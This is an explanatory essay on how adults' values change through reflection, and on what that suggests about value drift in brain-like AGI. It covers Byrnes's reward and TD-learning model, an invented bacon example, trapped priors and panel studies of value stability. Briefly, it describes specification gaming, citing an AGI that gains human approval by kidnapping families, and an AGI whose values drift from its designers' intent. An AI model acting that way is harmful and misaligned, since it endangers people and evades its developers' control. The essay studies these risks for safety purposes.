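# Reflective value change in adults as a model for value drift in brain-like AGI

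## Brain-like AGI, learned values and the question of drift

Reflective value change is a change in what a person cares about that comes largely from thinking, such as considering an argument, reinterpreting something, or re-examining an old commitment. For example, a forty-year-old woman who regards bees as small automatons might read an essay on insect minds and, some weeks later, be bothered when a neighbour sprays a nest, though she was never rewarded for caring about bees and never benefited from them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, mentions people who come to care about bees in this way, or who stop caring, as an ordinary example of how sympathy spreads and shrinks. The question for brain-like AGI is whether a machine that learns roughly as people do would change in the same way after its developers had shaped its values and deployed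 it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the whole range of things that people, and groups of people, do by thinking. A brain-like AGI would do them using the brain's principles of learning. No such system exists, so every claim about how one would behave rests on theory or on analogy with people.

Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, describes brain-like AGI as a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from a numerical reward. "Model-based" means the agent learns a world model, a representation of how things are and what an action would lead to, and tries out plans in it before acting. "Actor-critic" means one component proposes actions or thoughts while another scores them. The scoring component is the value function, and the good-or-bad score a thought has at a given moment is its valence. The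 reward comes from outside this learning, from a reward function in the source code that programmers could write however they liked.

### A learner and what steers it

Byrnes bases this design on a claim about the brain from *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), the third post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. He argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum have their learning rules from the start, but their early output is useless to the infant (a random twitch, say) and becomes useful only as experience adjusts billions or trillions of parameters. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds what the genome fixed in advance, including goosebumps in the cold, a hunger signal when the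 body runs short of food, and the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

Innate drives, such as pain, hunger and social feeling, are built-in signals that mark experiences as good or bad. Their counterpart in a machine is the reward function. Byrnes argues that squirrel and human cortexes run loosely similar learning algorithms, and that they learn different things mainly because the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts while the human brainstem rewards, for instance, high social status. He admits that this is oversimplified.

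In this scheme, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to the concepts that a person thinks with, which matters a good deal for drift. A mouse has a hardwired circuit that makes it run away when a dark shape expands overhead. That circuit has to use the superior colliculus, a separate visual centre in the brainstem, because the genome cannot specify which neurons in the visual cortex will end up storing any particular learned pattern. Nor can it specify which neurons will store the concepts of debt, popularity and soy sauce (Byrnes's examples), or presumably those of justice or of bees as creatures with an inner life. So there can be no innate drive for justice as such. If an adult cares about justice, some learned link connects that concept to drives that do not contain it, and further learning could in principle alter the link.

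Byrnes goes further and traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to innate drives. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces revisions to the series, gives several reasons. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would emit random outputs forever if its reward were always zero, and would not start fighting for justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociality, as well as groups that orchestrate aggression. And a cortex that only predicted its inputs would learn to describe the world but would never arrive at an "ought". The MuZero argument shows that an agent needs some reward before it can want anything, but it leaves open how far thinking can then move the agent's desires away from its rewards. Desires that come only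 "indirectly" from innate drives could differ greatly from them.

Scientists also disagree about learning from scratch. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among its likely supporters, and most evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, among its likely opponents. These psychologists hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, broadly sympathetic to Byrnes, describes his theory as "far from validated in its details" but cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes would expect to find innate, specialised circuits in roughly those regions. If the modular view is right, some adult values may be harder to revise than Byrnes's theory implies, and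 people would be a poorer guide to a machine without such modules.

### Four things that go by the name of "values"

People use "values" to mean at least four things, and the woman with the bees has all of them. Her innate drives include whatever circuitry makes it unpleasant to think about another creature's distress. Her learned values are what she has come to want or avoid during her lifetime, which now includes the safety of a nest. Her stated moral judgements are the claims she would endorse, such as "it is wrong to kill bees for convenience". Her behaviour is what she does about a nest under her own roof.

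A person's innate drives, explicit goals, endorsed views and behavior can differ from one another. Byrnes gives wanting to get out of debt as an example of an explicit goal that isn't an innate drive. It develops from innate drives and learned content together, since the brainstem has no built-in concept of debt. A student can endorse a conclusion in a seminar without feeling motivated to act on it. Someone threatened with a gun may act against her values even though they haven't changed, and a rise in the price of meat can change what a household eats without changing anyone's opinion of animals.

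A study of stated judgements, behaviour, drives or learned values is not automatically evidence about the other three. Questionnaires record stated judgements, purchase records show behaviour, and experiments on the hypothalamus bear on drives. The designers of a brain-like AGI would most want to know about learned values. In people, researchers have to infer these from what someone says and does, preferably over a long period and when acting on the value means giving something up. The inference is weakest when a participant answers a question about an argument five minutes after reading it.

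A brain-like AGI would have the same division between a reward function and learned values. Its programmers could read the reward function because they wrote it, which is an advantage over the human case. But its learned values would be stored in an enormous unlabelled structure that kept changing as the system ran.

### What counts as a change

Nora Ammann, a researcher who has written about the malleability of human values and the problems it raises, distinguishes three kinds of value change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same question. For example, Anna eats meat, comes to believe that animals matter morally, and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person adds a value without dropping any, as when Bob still values courage but comes to value compassion too. In refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant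 not knowingly saying false things, but later comes to think that deceiving someone with true sentences is also dishonest.

Designers would probably fear replacement most, but it should also be the easiest kind of change to notice, since the agent's new judgement contradicts its old one. They could miss refinement, because Clara would use the same word for her value before and after, and she would pass any test that only checked whether she cared about honesty.

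On Ammann's account, a genuine value change has to show in the person's practical reasoning and behaviour, and it has to be one that could have gone another way. A child who finds all violence atrocious might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to defend the state's monopoly on force on the grounds that it reduces the total amount of violence. The early aversion does not determine which. If only one outcome had been possible, one could say that a latent value had unfolded and that nothing had really changed.

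A change in belief or tactics is different from a change in values. A man who likes chocolate and believes there is some in a yellow box will want the box. When he finds it empty, he loses interest in the box but still likes chocolate as much as before. A sceptic could try to explain every apparent change in values this way. On this view, someone who learns to love poetry has only found another source of pleasure, and the woman with the bees was always against suffering and has learned where more of it occurs. Ammann replies that one can always postulate a deeper, constant value behind any shift, so doing so explains nothing.

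That answer works against the objection as a general claim, but less well in particular cases, and the bees are a hard one. A rough test is whether the woman's concern would survive losing the belief behind it. Suppose she learns that the essay was wrong about insect nervous systems. If she stops caring about the nest right away, only her beliefs had changed. If she still cares, and still thinks she is right to, the concern has become a value of its own. Many real cases will be mixed, and what starts as a tactic may become a value over time.

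Ammann also gives a general reason to expect values to change. No finite mind begins with a representation of every situation the world can produce, so people encounter things they have no evaluative stance towards yet, and forming one changes the set of values they hold. This argument applies to a brain-like AGI with little adjustment, because it requires only a bounded agent in a world larger than its model. But it supports development much more strongly than replacement, because an agent can form a view about something new while keeping all its old ones.

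Value drift, then, is the movement of an agent's values away from how they were first shaped, whether or not the change is an improvement. The word "drift" usually suggests decay, but a neutral sense is more useful because judging a change to be an improvement requires a standard, and often the standard itself has changed. The woman thinks she now sees something she used to miss, while her brother may think she has gone soft. Byrnes faces a version of this problem when he worries that an AGI might draw its "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare it counts, too narrowly or too widely. He defines both errors relative to what the designers hoped for. An AGI that began to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears would have drifted, and so would one that began to care about people its designers had overlooked. He lists a "value drift dilemma" among the problems he is still struggling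 with.

### Learning that does not stop

A single human lifetime is a better model for value drift in a brain-like AGI than the evolution of the species. Evolution alters genomes over many generations, whereas reflective value change happens in one person whose genome stays fixed and whose innate drives stay much the same. A brain-like AGI would similarly learn its values under a reward function that was already written. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, accordingly prefers to compare the genome to source code and a human lifetime to what the code learns when it runs. Learning within a lifetime is also much faster than evolution. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, assumes two brain updates a second and twenty years to a generation, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in one brain in the time natural selection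 takes to shift the species' genes slightly. Culture passes some learning from one generation to the next, but each adult still has to acquire it through their own learning.

The comparison with a human lifetime also requires a machine that keeps learning. In continual learning, an agent receives lasting updates while it is in use, and training never ends. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) formalizes this with two functions. An agent's policy π maps its compressed record of the past to probabilities over actions, and its learning rule σ maps the whole history of actions and observations to probabilities over policies. Freezing an agent at release in effect switches σ off, so a new observation can still change the agent's next action but not its policy.

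In most deployed reinforcement learning, developers train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has slipped. Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix". AlphaGo, for example, had a fixed policy when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One exception is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company collects users' responses and trains on them every one and a half to two hours. This method produced 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Another exception is a system Lyft introduced in 2021, which matches riders with drivers and updates its estimates from the results of its own matches. Lyft's team credited it with more than $30 million in additional revenue a year, and remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

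The Cursor and Lyft systems learn continually in a narrow sense. Each pursues measures of success that a company chose, and neither does anything like reconsidering them. Agents built on large language models can also change through the notes and instruction files that many of them keep and reread in later sessions. These files can alter an agent's behavior for months while its weights, the trained numbers inside the network, stay the same. Developers have mostly avoided updating these agents' weights during ordinary use, partly because careless updates damage abilities the model already had. According to the essay in Asterisk, no current AI is capable of fully continuous learning. The Cursor and Lyft systems are consistent with that claim if "fully" is read strictly.

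Continual learning also differs from a change of instructions. Behdin and colleagues list "evolving goals" among the reasons deployed agents should keep learning, by which they mean a changing reward function, as when a regulator imposes a new rule or a company's priorities shift. Value drift could happen even if the reward function stayed the same.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will build a brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks that large language models will not scale to general intelligence and that developers will end up with something like the brain's design. He forecasts a superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it might be more or less, and "who knows". According to the Asterisk essay, many AI researchers consider continuous learning and an explicit world model unnecessary, because a large enough language model may get by on what it has already stored.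 The essay concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Some questions about drift would still apply, since developers could add continual learning to a system otherwise unlike the brain.

A brain-like learning algorithm also would not guarantee that an AGI's values change the way a human's do. Byrnes expects developers to leave human social instincts out of the reward function by default. An AGI without those instincts might read the same essay on bees and believe all of it without changing its behavior.

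## How a brain-like agent's values are learned and rewritten

In Byrnes's model, a person's beliefs can change while their desires stay the same, because the two have separate learning algorithms. Byrnes claims in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that both algorithms run during every second of a person's life. One learns about the world from sensory input and looks for good plans, given what the person currently believes and wants. The other updates desires from reward. If someone tells Byrnes that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, his world model changes but his desires don't. If he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, he gains a new desire to do it again. This second algorithm can also remove desires. A depressed man may find that things he used to enjoy have become unpleasant, and stop wanting them.

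### Two algorithms running side by side

The brain learns beliefs by predicting what the senses will pick up next and correcting its world model when the prediction is wrong. Over the years, this builds the concepts a person thinks with, such as pigs and mortgages. Planning combines these concepts into a thought, such as "I'm going to get up now", and the value function gives the thought a valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, and if it is a plan for immediate action, the person will probably carry it out. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another one, perhaps about staying in bed.

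*Valence & Normativity*, the second post in Byrnes's series on valence, describes careful deliberation as a series of snap judgements. Someone who weighs a decision for an hour has many thoughts in a row, each with its own immediate valence, and there is no separate faculty that makes a final judgement.

Byrnes gives two sources for the valence of a thought. Sometimes an innate drive sets it directly. For example, when a hungry man starts eating, whatever he is thinking about at that moment (presumably the food) gets a high valence. Unless a drive overrides it, the brain uses the value function's guess, which is based on the valence of similar thoughts in the past. The desire-updating algorithm keeps adjusting these guesses.

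Byrnes thinks this algorithm is related to temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The textbook rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, which for a brain-like agent includes what it is thinking, and V(s) is the value function's current score for that state. The next state is s′, and its current score is V(s′). The reward received between s and s′ is r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves V(s). The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V(s).

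The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. The agent expected V(s), and a moment later it has a better estimate, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted score of the state it has reached. V(s) then moves towards the new estimate by a fraction α of the difference. If the two estimates agree, V(s) stays the same, however large the reward was. In Byrnes's example, opening Twitter may bring no reward in itself, but a notification that somebody liked a post often follows, so the score for opening Twitter moves towards the score for seeing the notification.

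The best-known evidence that brains use such a rule comes from Wolfram Schultz's work on dopamine in monkeys. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* recounts that once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue came before a treat, they released extra dopamine at the cue instead of when the treat arrived, and licked their lips at the same time. If the treat didn't appear, the dopamine neurons fired below their background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague realised that a TD learning signal would behave this way. A fully expected treat produces no error, an unexpected cue produces a positive error, and a missing treat produces a negative one.

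These experiments are good evidence that brains compute prediction errors and use them to learn what a cue is worth. They are much weaker evidence about how an adult's attitude to justice or meat might change, because the monkeys did not have to reconsider anything. Byrnes's other main assumption, that a single score can determine very different kinds of choice, has some support from philosophy of mind. In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers reports that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. But his claim covers only intuitive decisions, those made without explicit reasoning in words, whereas Byrnes extends it to everything people want, including the conclusions of moral reasoning. Carruthers also identifies valence with pleasantness, but Byrnes distinguishes them because a man who feels cold can be motivated to climb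 the stairs for his sweater without enjoying the climb.

Byrnes also departs from the textbook rule. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised July 2024), he notes that the rule adds reward to the next state's score, so V comes to estimate the sum of all future rewards. He suspects that brains do something closer to switching between the two, so that a strong innate signal replaces the guess instead of being added to it. V would then estimate the next such signal, whenever it might come. He argues partly from introspection, saying that he does not think of a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. The two versions coincide in some systems. AlphaGo received one reward per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the sum of its future rewards was the same as the next one. Byrnes doubts that the choice matters much for the big picture, but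 the switching version is his own conjecture, and he acknowledges that published work on reinforcement learning uses the sum.

### Four routes to a different choice

Suppose a man stops eating bacon after having it every Sunday for thirty years. The model allows four explanations, which differ in what has changed inside him.

He may have had new rewards. Perhaps a bad batch of bacon made him ill, and the desire-updating algorithm lowered bacon's score. His learned values changed, but he did not have to think about anything, so the change is not reflective.

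He may have new beliefs and the same values, like the man who lost interest in the yellow box but not in chocolate. His doctor has told him that his cholesterol is high, and he now expects bacon on Sunday to have a consequence he never wanted. The value function stores the same scores as before, so he should return to bacon without a struggle if the laboratory turns out to have mixed up the samples.

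Or he may have acquired new associations for a concept that already carried valence. Byrnes describes concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations, which shift as a person learns and thinks. He suggests, as a simple model, that the valence of a thought is some kind of weighted average over its pieces, with weights that depend on what the person is paying attention to. The valence of imagining a teddy bear on one's bed would depend on separate scores for that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things. If a documentary leaves the man thinking of a pig whenhe thinks of bacon, the score he already had for suffering animals gains weight in that thought, where it used to have almost none. This can happen without his learning any new fact, since he always knew where bacon came from.

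Byrnes thinks that much political argument works on associations in this way. He borrows from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, the description of a game in which one player links a vague concept to as many good things as she can, while her opponent links it to bad ones. In Byrnes's view, the players are fighting over a rule of thumb for judging plans: the more a plan involves the concept, the better (or worse) it probably is. Such a rule can have surprisingly little effect on particular decisions. For example, Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, although Byrnes likes the sound of the word "capitalism" and his friend dislikes it. Anyone who tried to track value drift by measuring how an agent feels about big, vague concepts could therefore detect changes that hardly affect its decisions, or miss changes that affect them substantially.

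Finally, the man may have thought about this so often that the stored score changed without any new experience of bacon or pigs. The states s and s′ in the TD rule can both be thoughts. If one thought often leads straight to another, the score of the earlier thought moves towards the score of the later one, whatever is happening outside. In Byrnes's example, a person likes the idea of going to the gym because it would fulfil her New Year's resolution, but dislikes it because the gym is loud and cold. If she flips between these two thoughts within a second or two, he expects the resolution to become a bit less motivating, and the noise and cold a bit less aversive.

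This last route, which one could call rehearsal, matters most for reflective value change but has the weakest evidence. It follows from the TD rule if the rule applies to trains of thought, but Byrnes supports that step with examples like the gym, not experiments. In support of rehearsal, a reader's comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* says that hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the eighteenth century, yet some people now feel them viscerally because repeated exposure has carried the ideas from their world models into their value functions. This may be right, but people who adopt such ideas often find friends who admire them for it, so new rewards could have produced the same feelings.

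### An illustrative example: the bacon breakfast

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how an argument could turn into a lasting change. Suppose that a woman's thought of a bacon breakfast has three pieces: taste, which scores +6, habit, which scores +2, and animal suffering, which scores −9. She gives taste and habit full weight, but she rarely thinks about the pig, so animal suffering has an attention weight of only 0.1. With a plain weighted sum, which is easier to follow than an average, the valence of the thought is

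6 + 2 + 0.1 × (−9) = 7.1

The example also assumes that her value function stores a score for "bacon breakfast" as a whole, which is her snap reaction when she does not consider the pieces. This score also starts at 7.1.

One evening a friend gives her an argument about pig farming, and the attention weight of animal suffering goes up to 0.6. The valence is now

6 + 2 + 0.6 × (−9) = 2.6

The scores for the three pieces have not changed. If porridge scores 4, she will have porridge the next morning as long as she is still thinking about the argument. A week later she has stopped thinking about it, her snap reaction to bacon still scores 7.1, and so she has bacon. An experimenter who tested her only on the first morning would have wrongly concluded that the argument had converted her.

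Now suppose that she goes over the argument every time bacon comes to mind. The thought of a bacon breakfast (s, with a stored score of 7.1) leads to the fuller thought with the pig in view (s′, with a score of 2.6). Nothing else happens, so r is 0. If γ is 1 and α is 0.2, meaning that the stored score moves a fifth of the way at each rehearsal, the TD rule gives

7.1 + 0.2 × (0 + 2.6 − 7.1) = 6.2

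A second rehearsal brings the score to 5.5. At the sixth it falls below the score for porridge, and after ten it is about 3.1. From the sixth rehearsal on, she will tend to choose porridge even on mornings when she doesn't think about the pig. Her values have then changed in a sense in which they had not after the conversation with her friend.

Then she goes to stay with her parents, who serve bacon every day, and she stops going over the argument. She enjoys the taste and barely thinks about the pig, so each meal gives her an experience worth 7.1 and moves the stored score a fifth of the way towards that figure.

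| Number of repetitions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after rehearsals, with no bacon eaten | 7.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Score after enjoyable meals that follow, with no rehearsal | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Two breakfasts are enough to put bacon ahead of porridge again. If she alternated one rehearsal with one enjoyable meal, the score would eventually swing between about 4.6 and 5.1, and bacon would stay ahead of porridge. With three rehearsals to every meal, the score would swing between about 3.4 and 4.1.

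In this model, a conviction that conflicts with an enjoyable habit has to be rehearsed for as long as the habit continues. But once she consistently chooses porridge over bacon, she no longer has the enjoyable meals that pulled the score back. A few extra rehearsals in the first month might therefore decide what she eats for years. The speed of these changes depends on α, which nobody has measured for an adult's moral attitudes. If α drops steeply after childhood, even a hundred rehearsals might have little effect.

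The example also keeps the score for animal suffering at −9 throughout, which is probably its most doubtful simplification. By the same logic as the gym example, a woman who keeps pairing the suffering of pigs with a breakfast she loves should find the suffering slightly less dreadful each time. Byrnes's account of compassion suggests why this need not happen. He writes that when he thinks about someone else's suffering, an innate drive produces a displeasure as real and immediate as stubbing his toe. If the woman's compassion extends to pigs, each rehearsal would bring a fresh negative reward, which would keep the score for suffering low. It would also make r negative, so the score for bacon would fall faster than in the table. An AGI whose reward function contained nothing like this drive might learn a negative score for animal suffering in training and then gradually lose it by thinking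 about that suffering.

The woman also needs a motive to rehearse the argument, because thoughts of suffering pigs have negative valence and she will tend to stop thinking them. Byrnes thinks that, for much the same reason, people spend too little time considering how their hopeful plans might fail. Her motive could be the idea of herself as a person who faces facts, or the good opinion of her friend (Byrnes proposes an innate drive for this, called Approval Reward). Reframing can also help. Someone who finds it demoralising to imagine her enemies winning a war can imagine them losing it instead, and the woman might similarly dwell on the thought that she is giving up bacon to spare the pigs.

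However, that thought does not fit the weighted sum well. It contains the concept of animal suffering, so under the weighted sum she should feel worse about sparing the pigs the more terrible she finds their suffering, but she feels better. Byrnes discusses similar cases and maintains that valence is still roughly linear, because concepts can be subtler than they look. For example, "pigs that I am sparing" could be a separate concept with a positive score. He adds that he does not know the details and would not publish them if he did, because they would help people build AGI. The linear model is hard to test, because a defender can explain any exception by proposing another concept.

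Thinking and reward could also push a brain-like AGI's values in opposite directions, but its programmers would choose the rewards, in place of human ones such as an enjoyable meal. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the two learning algorithms together bring an AGI's desires ever closer to its reward function, including any mistakes in it. If positive feedback from people is part of the reward, for instance, the AGI could get more of it by kidnapping their families. This is specification gaming, earning high reward in ways the designer did not intend. Developers therefore could not rely on reward to return a drifting AGI to the values they intended. Reward would move the AGI's desires towards the reward function they had actually written, unless they switched off some of the value updates, which has its own dangers.

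### How a learned reaction can shield itself from correction

The breakfasts at her parents' house changed the woman's score because eating bacon triggers an innate reward, but many learned reactions are not followed by such a signal. Byrnes illustrates the problem with a simple circuit that learns when to produce digestive enzymes. Most of the time the brainstem follows the learned predictor's output, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". It switches to "override mode" only when it has evidence of its own, for example that food has arrived and there are too few enzymes, or that enzymes have been flowing for a long time without any food arriving.

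In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor is trained on its own output. While the situation stays the same, the prediction matches its target, so the predictor learns nothing. An ancient worm-like creature could dig in the same sand for many minutes without changing its later predictions. Similarly, a person who dwelt on a single unchanging thought, with no innate drive involved, would learn nothing from it. Rehearsal can change a score in this mode only because one thought leads to another, and the new thought's score becomes the target for the old one.

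Byrnes believes fear can get stuck in this way. Suppose the mere idea of a spider leads a man's brain to predict strong physiological arousal. The prediction triggers the arousal, which then confirms the prediction. Nothing in his brain gives the predictor a signal it could learn from to correct the reaction to garden spiders, which don't merit it. According to Byrnes, the fear may survive thousands of encounters.

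He connects this with an idea from Alexander (2021), *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*. A prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence, and Alexander calls it trapped when it resists correction because it affects how the person perceives that evidence. His simplest case is phobias, which he contrasts with ordinary habituation. If experimenters ring a bell and then shock a rat, the rat soon learns to cower at the bell. If they keep ringing the bell without the shock, the rat gradually loses its fear. In a phobia this process fails. When a woman who was growled at by a big dog in childhood meets a friendly dog, her fear is strong enough to make the encounter frightening, so it may strengthen her fear when it should have weakened it.

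Alexander thinks the fear distorts what the person perceives, while Byrnes thinks the bodily reaction confirms the fear that produced it. Both could be true of the same phobia. Alexander recommends gradual exposure, so that safe experiences can register. Byrnes's favourite case is a more abrupt exposure, described by the psychotherapist David Burns. Burns was afraid of heights at school but wanted to join the stage crew for a production of *Brigadoon*. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder, with nothing to hold on to, until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and afterwards he loved working near the ceiling. Byrnes's explanation is that after so long with nothing happening, an innate circuit forced Burns's heart rate and stress hormones back to normal while the predictors were still signalling danger,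 which finally produced an error to learn from. Byrnes thinks this story is right but admits that it "feels like speculation piled on top of speculation", and it also relies on Burns's memory of his schooldays.

Alexander thinks that political and religious convictions can become trapped as well, so that new information only strengthens them. He gives examples but does not establish how common this is. Some people hold on to a view because they have good reasons for it, so not every stubborn conviction works like a phobia.

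Shielding part of the brain from correction can also preserve good values, and Byrnes argues that human compassion depends on such a shield. In his hypothesis, part of the brain learns to recognise other people with the help of hardwired cues, such as faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. It updates only while such cues are present, but it still responds to the thought of other people when they are absent. A man who profits from cheating an absent friend therefore does not learn to stop caring about the friend, although a simple reading of the TD rule suggests that he should. Byrnes calls this account oversimplified. If it is even roughly right, the stability of a person's values depends partly on when each value can update, and a brain-like AGI would have this protection only if its programmers worked out how to build it.

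## How far adult values move

In the bacon example, a few weeks of rehearsal could determine what a woman ate for years. To find out how often adults change in a lasting way, researchers use panel studies, in which they ask the same people the same questions several years apart. In most of these studies, people's values change slightly over a decade, and large changes are rare.

### Ten values over the years

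Much of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values but rank them differently. The values fall into four groups. Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) conflicts with openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). Self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism, both of which concern the welfare of others) conflicts with self-enhancement (power and achievement). Participants rate how important each value is to them, or how much they resemble someone who holds it.

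Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. If it is close to 1, people have kept their places relative to one another. Mean change is the change in the group's average score. Researchers need both figures because either one alone can miss a change in values. If everyone in a town became more devoted to tradition by the same amount, rank-order stability would still be perfect. If half the town became more devoted to tradition and the other half less, the mean might not change.

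Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave a questionnaire to 270 Italians, aged 20 to 28, three times over eight years. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so their values seem to have become more stable. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to them and achievement less important, while openness to change stayed the same.

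Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their value priorities "highly stable". The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at age 50 and less so afterwards. The mean changes were tiny. In a later comparison, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) put the study's fall in openness to change at 0.04 to 0.10 points on roughly an eight-point scale.

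Three years is a short time to look for drift, and Smallenbroek and colleagues had much longer records. One set covers 242 German peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. They came to care more about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, which raised their average conservation score from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41. Openness to change fell during their thirties, perhaps because careers and small children left little room for it, and then returned to its starting point. In a representative panel of 19,566 Germans, all four groups of values changed up to the age of 40.

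Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values go on developing in adulthood, partly because about 45 per cent of the variation in the activists' scores was within individuals over time. But that figure includes careless answers and passing moods, and steady individual trends explained only 2.8 to 5.5 per cent of the variation. The correlations also suggest that little of the change accumulated. Scores from neighbouring interviews, three and a half years apart, had an average correlation of about 0.6. The intraclass correlation, which covers all the interviews, up to 18 years apart, was 0.55 to 0.58. It should have been well below 0.6 if lasting changes had accumulated. However, the sample is a small group of volunteers, and people who answer a questionnaire for 18 years may be unusually steady.

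Large upheavals seem to change adults' values less than one might expect. Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications on 25 samples of adults and found moderate to high rank-order stability even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes were small and rarely went in the direction that theory predicted. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues, whose work the review covers, studied Ingrian Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. The migrants' values shifted after the move, but a later follow-up found that they had moved back towards what they were before. The review also mentions preliminary experiments in which interventions did change people's values, so stability in ordinary life does not show that adult values cannot be changed.

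All these studies measure how people rate general words or descriptions, so they would miss a refinement like Clara's new understanding of honesty.

### Lasting change or fluctuation?

A different answer in a survey may mean that a person has changed, or only that she was in an odd mood or misread the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to separate these possibilities. They considered someone who answers the same question every year, for example whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. In their "active updating" model,

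y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

Here y(t) is her answer at time t, and v(t) stands for whatever new considerations have come up since the last time. They become part of the starting point for her next answer. In the "settled dispositions" model,

y(t) = U + v(t)

where U is a baseline that she had already formed before the study began. New considerations affect one answer and then disappear.

Three interviews are enough to compare the models. If people's dispositions are settled, their first two answers predict the third equally well, so φ, the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer, should be 0.5. If people update, the first answer adds nothing to the second, and φ should move towards 1. Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed three panels of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over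 four years.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, about 40 per cent. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One of the higher estimates, 0.62, was for a question about whether a woman pregnant because of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half, or 129 people, should have kept their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

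That estimate is probably too low by a factor of two, because the expected 129 already include some of the people who had changed for good. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would also have kept their new answer. But 37 people are only 1.6 per cent of the sample. Rates like this can add up over a lifetime. If 1 per cent of adults changed their minds for good about a question every two years, and they were different people each time, a fifth of the population would have done so after forty years.

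The method has other weaknesses, which Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Measurement error looks the same as temporary change and pushes φ towards 0.5. A shift that moves everybody equally does not affect φ. Yet they reached a similar result with different statistics in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). Analysing the three panels separately gave them 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted best in 71 per cent of these and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Only the questions about whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, or had a gun at home favoured updating in every panel. A gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so this is some evidence that the 2021 method can detect lasting change where it exists.

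The exceptions are more informative about drift than the average. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were changing sides and the subject was constantly in the news. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. People's view of themselves as liberal or conservative showed no lasting change after age 30, whereas changes of political party tended to last at any age. Churchgoing also showed more lasting change than most private opinions. Someone who joins a congregation makes friends there who give her reasons to keep coming, whereas a private change of mind has no such support.

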